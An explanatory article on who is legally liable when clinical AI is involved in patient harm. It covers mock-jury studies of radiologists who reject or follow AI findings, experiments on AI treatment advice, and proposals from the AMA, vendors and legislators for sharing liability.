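Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to decide hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published one such study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people read about two patients suing a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality on a chest scan. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

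A second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

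| Missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025: AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read once | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read before and after AI | 74 of 140 (53%) |

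The radiologist made the same mistake in every row, but participants judged it much more harshly if the AI had found the bleed. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be chance, since each group in the 2025 study had fewer than 300 people. The results are therefore good evidence that disagreeing with a correct AI hurts the radiologist, but little evidence that agreeing with a wrong one helps. Results were similar in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim's report of 23 November 2026 brought these 2025 findings to a wider audience but did not add a new experiment.

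Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they had information about the AI's errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, fewer participants ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it cleared that actually contain the abnormality. Data on the AI's errors also reduced the number who ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as infallible, and told AJMC (2026) that they are vulnerable to overestimating its accuracy. In a real trial, the two sides would probably argue over which error rate to use.

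Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, since 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful judgment and a single reading as deference to the AI. That explanation is uncertain, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the AI's advice and so had not deferred to it. Participants may instead have valued the extra effort.

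The 2026 experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it cannot separate the two effects. Adding a group in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result available both times could have separated them. The double reading also did not help this patient, who received the same wrong result. Clinical experiments give only mixed support for reading before seeing the AI's result, so a hospital that adopts this practice to reduce lawsuits should still measure whether it reduces missed bleeds. The hospital would also need to store the first reading so that the radiologist could prove it took place.

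### Rejecting advice on treatment

The other main experiments concern AI that recommends treatment, which is relevant here because the same program may also read the data. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which a physician's decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice.

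Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German physicians. In their case, a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after a standard or unusual dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

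| What the physician did | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave an unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's support for the physician's dose raised the rating by 0.42 points, whether or not the dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. AI advice therefore worked a little like a second opinion, making an unusual dose look more reasonable if the AI had supported it and a standard dose look less reasonable if the AI had advised against it.

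The German physicians' ratings matter because German judges rely on medical experts. The physicians rated every decision more favourably than either group of laypeople did. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one, which suggests that courts that rely on experts might protect a doctor who follows unusual AI advice. However, only 248 physicians took part, all recruited through four university hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues caution that they may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts.

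All the averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. On average, respondents judged that even a physician who rejected standard advice and harmed the patient had acted as a reasonable practitioner might. The AI's advice shifted opinions by less than a point, so it may decide a close case but would probably matter less in a clear one.

### From invented cases to the incentive to defer

Unlike a person answering a survey alone, real jurors hear witnesses for both sides, may look at the scan themselves and discuss the case with each other. Cheng and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that Bernstein's participants had fewer details than real jurors would. A lawyer could also argue that a radiologist who read the scan twice had two chances to see the bleed and an explicit warning before the second, an argument the experiment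 did not include.

The experiments also start after the harm has occurred. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute, although it often is. Many American malpractice claims never reach a verdict, so jurors' attitudes matter mainly because they influence what insurers and lawyers expect when they settle. The direction of the results is fairly credible because different teams found it in different cases, but the percentages are poor predictors of how often doctors would lose.

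Using AI may not raise a radiologist's overall legal risk, even if it makes jurors more likely to side with a patient whose bleed was missed, because the radiologist may also miss fewer bleeds. Suppose the AI had flagged 80% of the bleeds that a radiologist still missed. Based on the 2025 percentages, about 68% of mock jurors would side with the patient on average, up from 56% without AI. But if the radiologist missed at least 18% fewer bleeds with the AI's help, the number of lost cases would not rise.

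For a single disputed scan, though, doctors have an incentive to agree with the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer, who worked on both treatment studies, advised doctors to accept a standard recommendation unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong. Even if the recommendation is unusual, he said, "when in doubt, accept the recommendation." He said doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its recommendation, because doing so may prevent the harm that would lead to a lawsuit.

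In diagnosis, a radiologist who dismisses the AI's alarm risks a lawsuit over a missed disease, while one who reports a bleed that the AI did not flag risks much less. Fear of liability should therefore mostly make doctors accept more alarms, not more all-clears. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

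### Proposals for sharing the loss

Physicians' groups argue that doctors carry too much of the liability. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, warns that doctors may be accused of negligence if they reject correct AI advice, and may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, if they follow bad advice. Medical Protection has a direct interest in fewer claims against its members, and its foundation funded the work by Habli and colleagues. But the American mock juries support its warning about rejecting correct advice. Researchers at Johns Hopkins made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, noting that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

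On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). At the end of the month, an issue brief set out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argued that physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

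On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates called for new laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The laws would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient. The AMA wants protection for physicians who use AI as intended, too, and wants hospitals and others that require a specific product to be responsible for harmful errors resulting from that use.

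The principle of control makes sense for the cases above. A radiologist controls whether to look at the scan, a hospital controls whether the data arrive, and a developer controls how the software handles a pacemaker. A blanket shield would fit the principle less well, because a doctor protected both for accepting AI advice and for rejecting it would have less legal reason to open the recording. In England, where standalone software generally falls outside strict product liability, the patient might also have nobody else who is easy to sue. Phillips points out that the developer may be abroad or insolvent. The AMA's proposal to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance would help with insolvency.

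Contracts can shift the cost away from the software company. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its legal losses, the hospital may have to pay even when the software was at fault. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief targets such clauses in vendors' contracts. A licence can also state that doctors make all final decisions. Bettelheim reports that such a term protected the developer of a heart-screening tool from liability in a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023. The new EU directive would not let a manufacturer rely on such a term against an injured patient, although companies can still divide the cost between themselves.

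Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, because hospitals can struggle to find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Radiologists have been divided. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

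When an autonomous product reads an image, no clinician reviews the reading, so there is no reviewer to blame if it is wrong. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has accepted liability for its software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Accepting liability is easier for the maker of a product with one narrow task and a measured error rate than for the maker of a chatbot that answers any question. The company's acceptance doesn't cover a clinic's mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or failing to send someone with a positive result to a specialist.

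A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would go further and license companies to provide care through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a patient who relied on such a service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, which would make it easier to establish a duty of care. To keep its licence after a two-year provisional period, the company would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. But if the state did not decide on its application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither state passed one.
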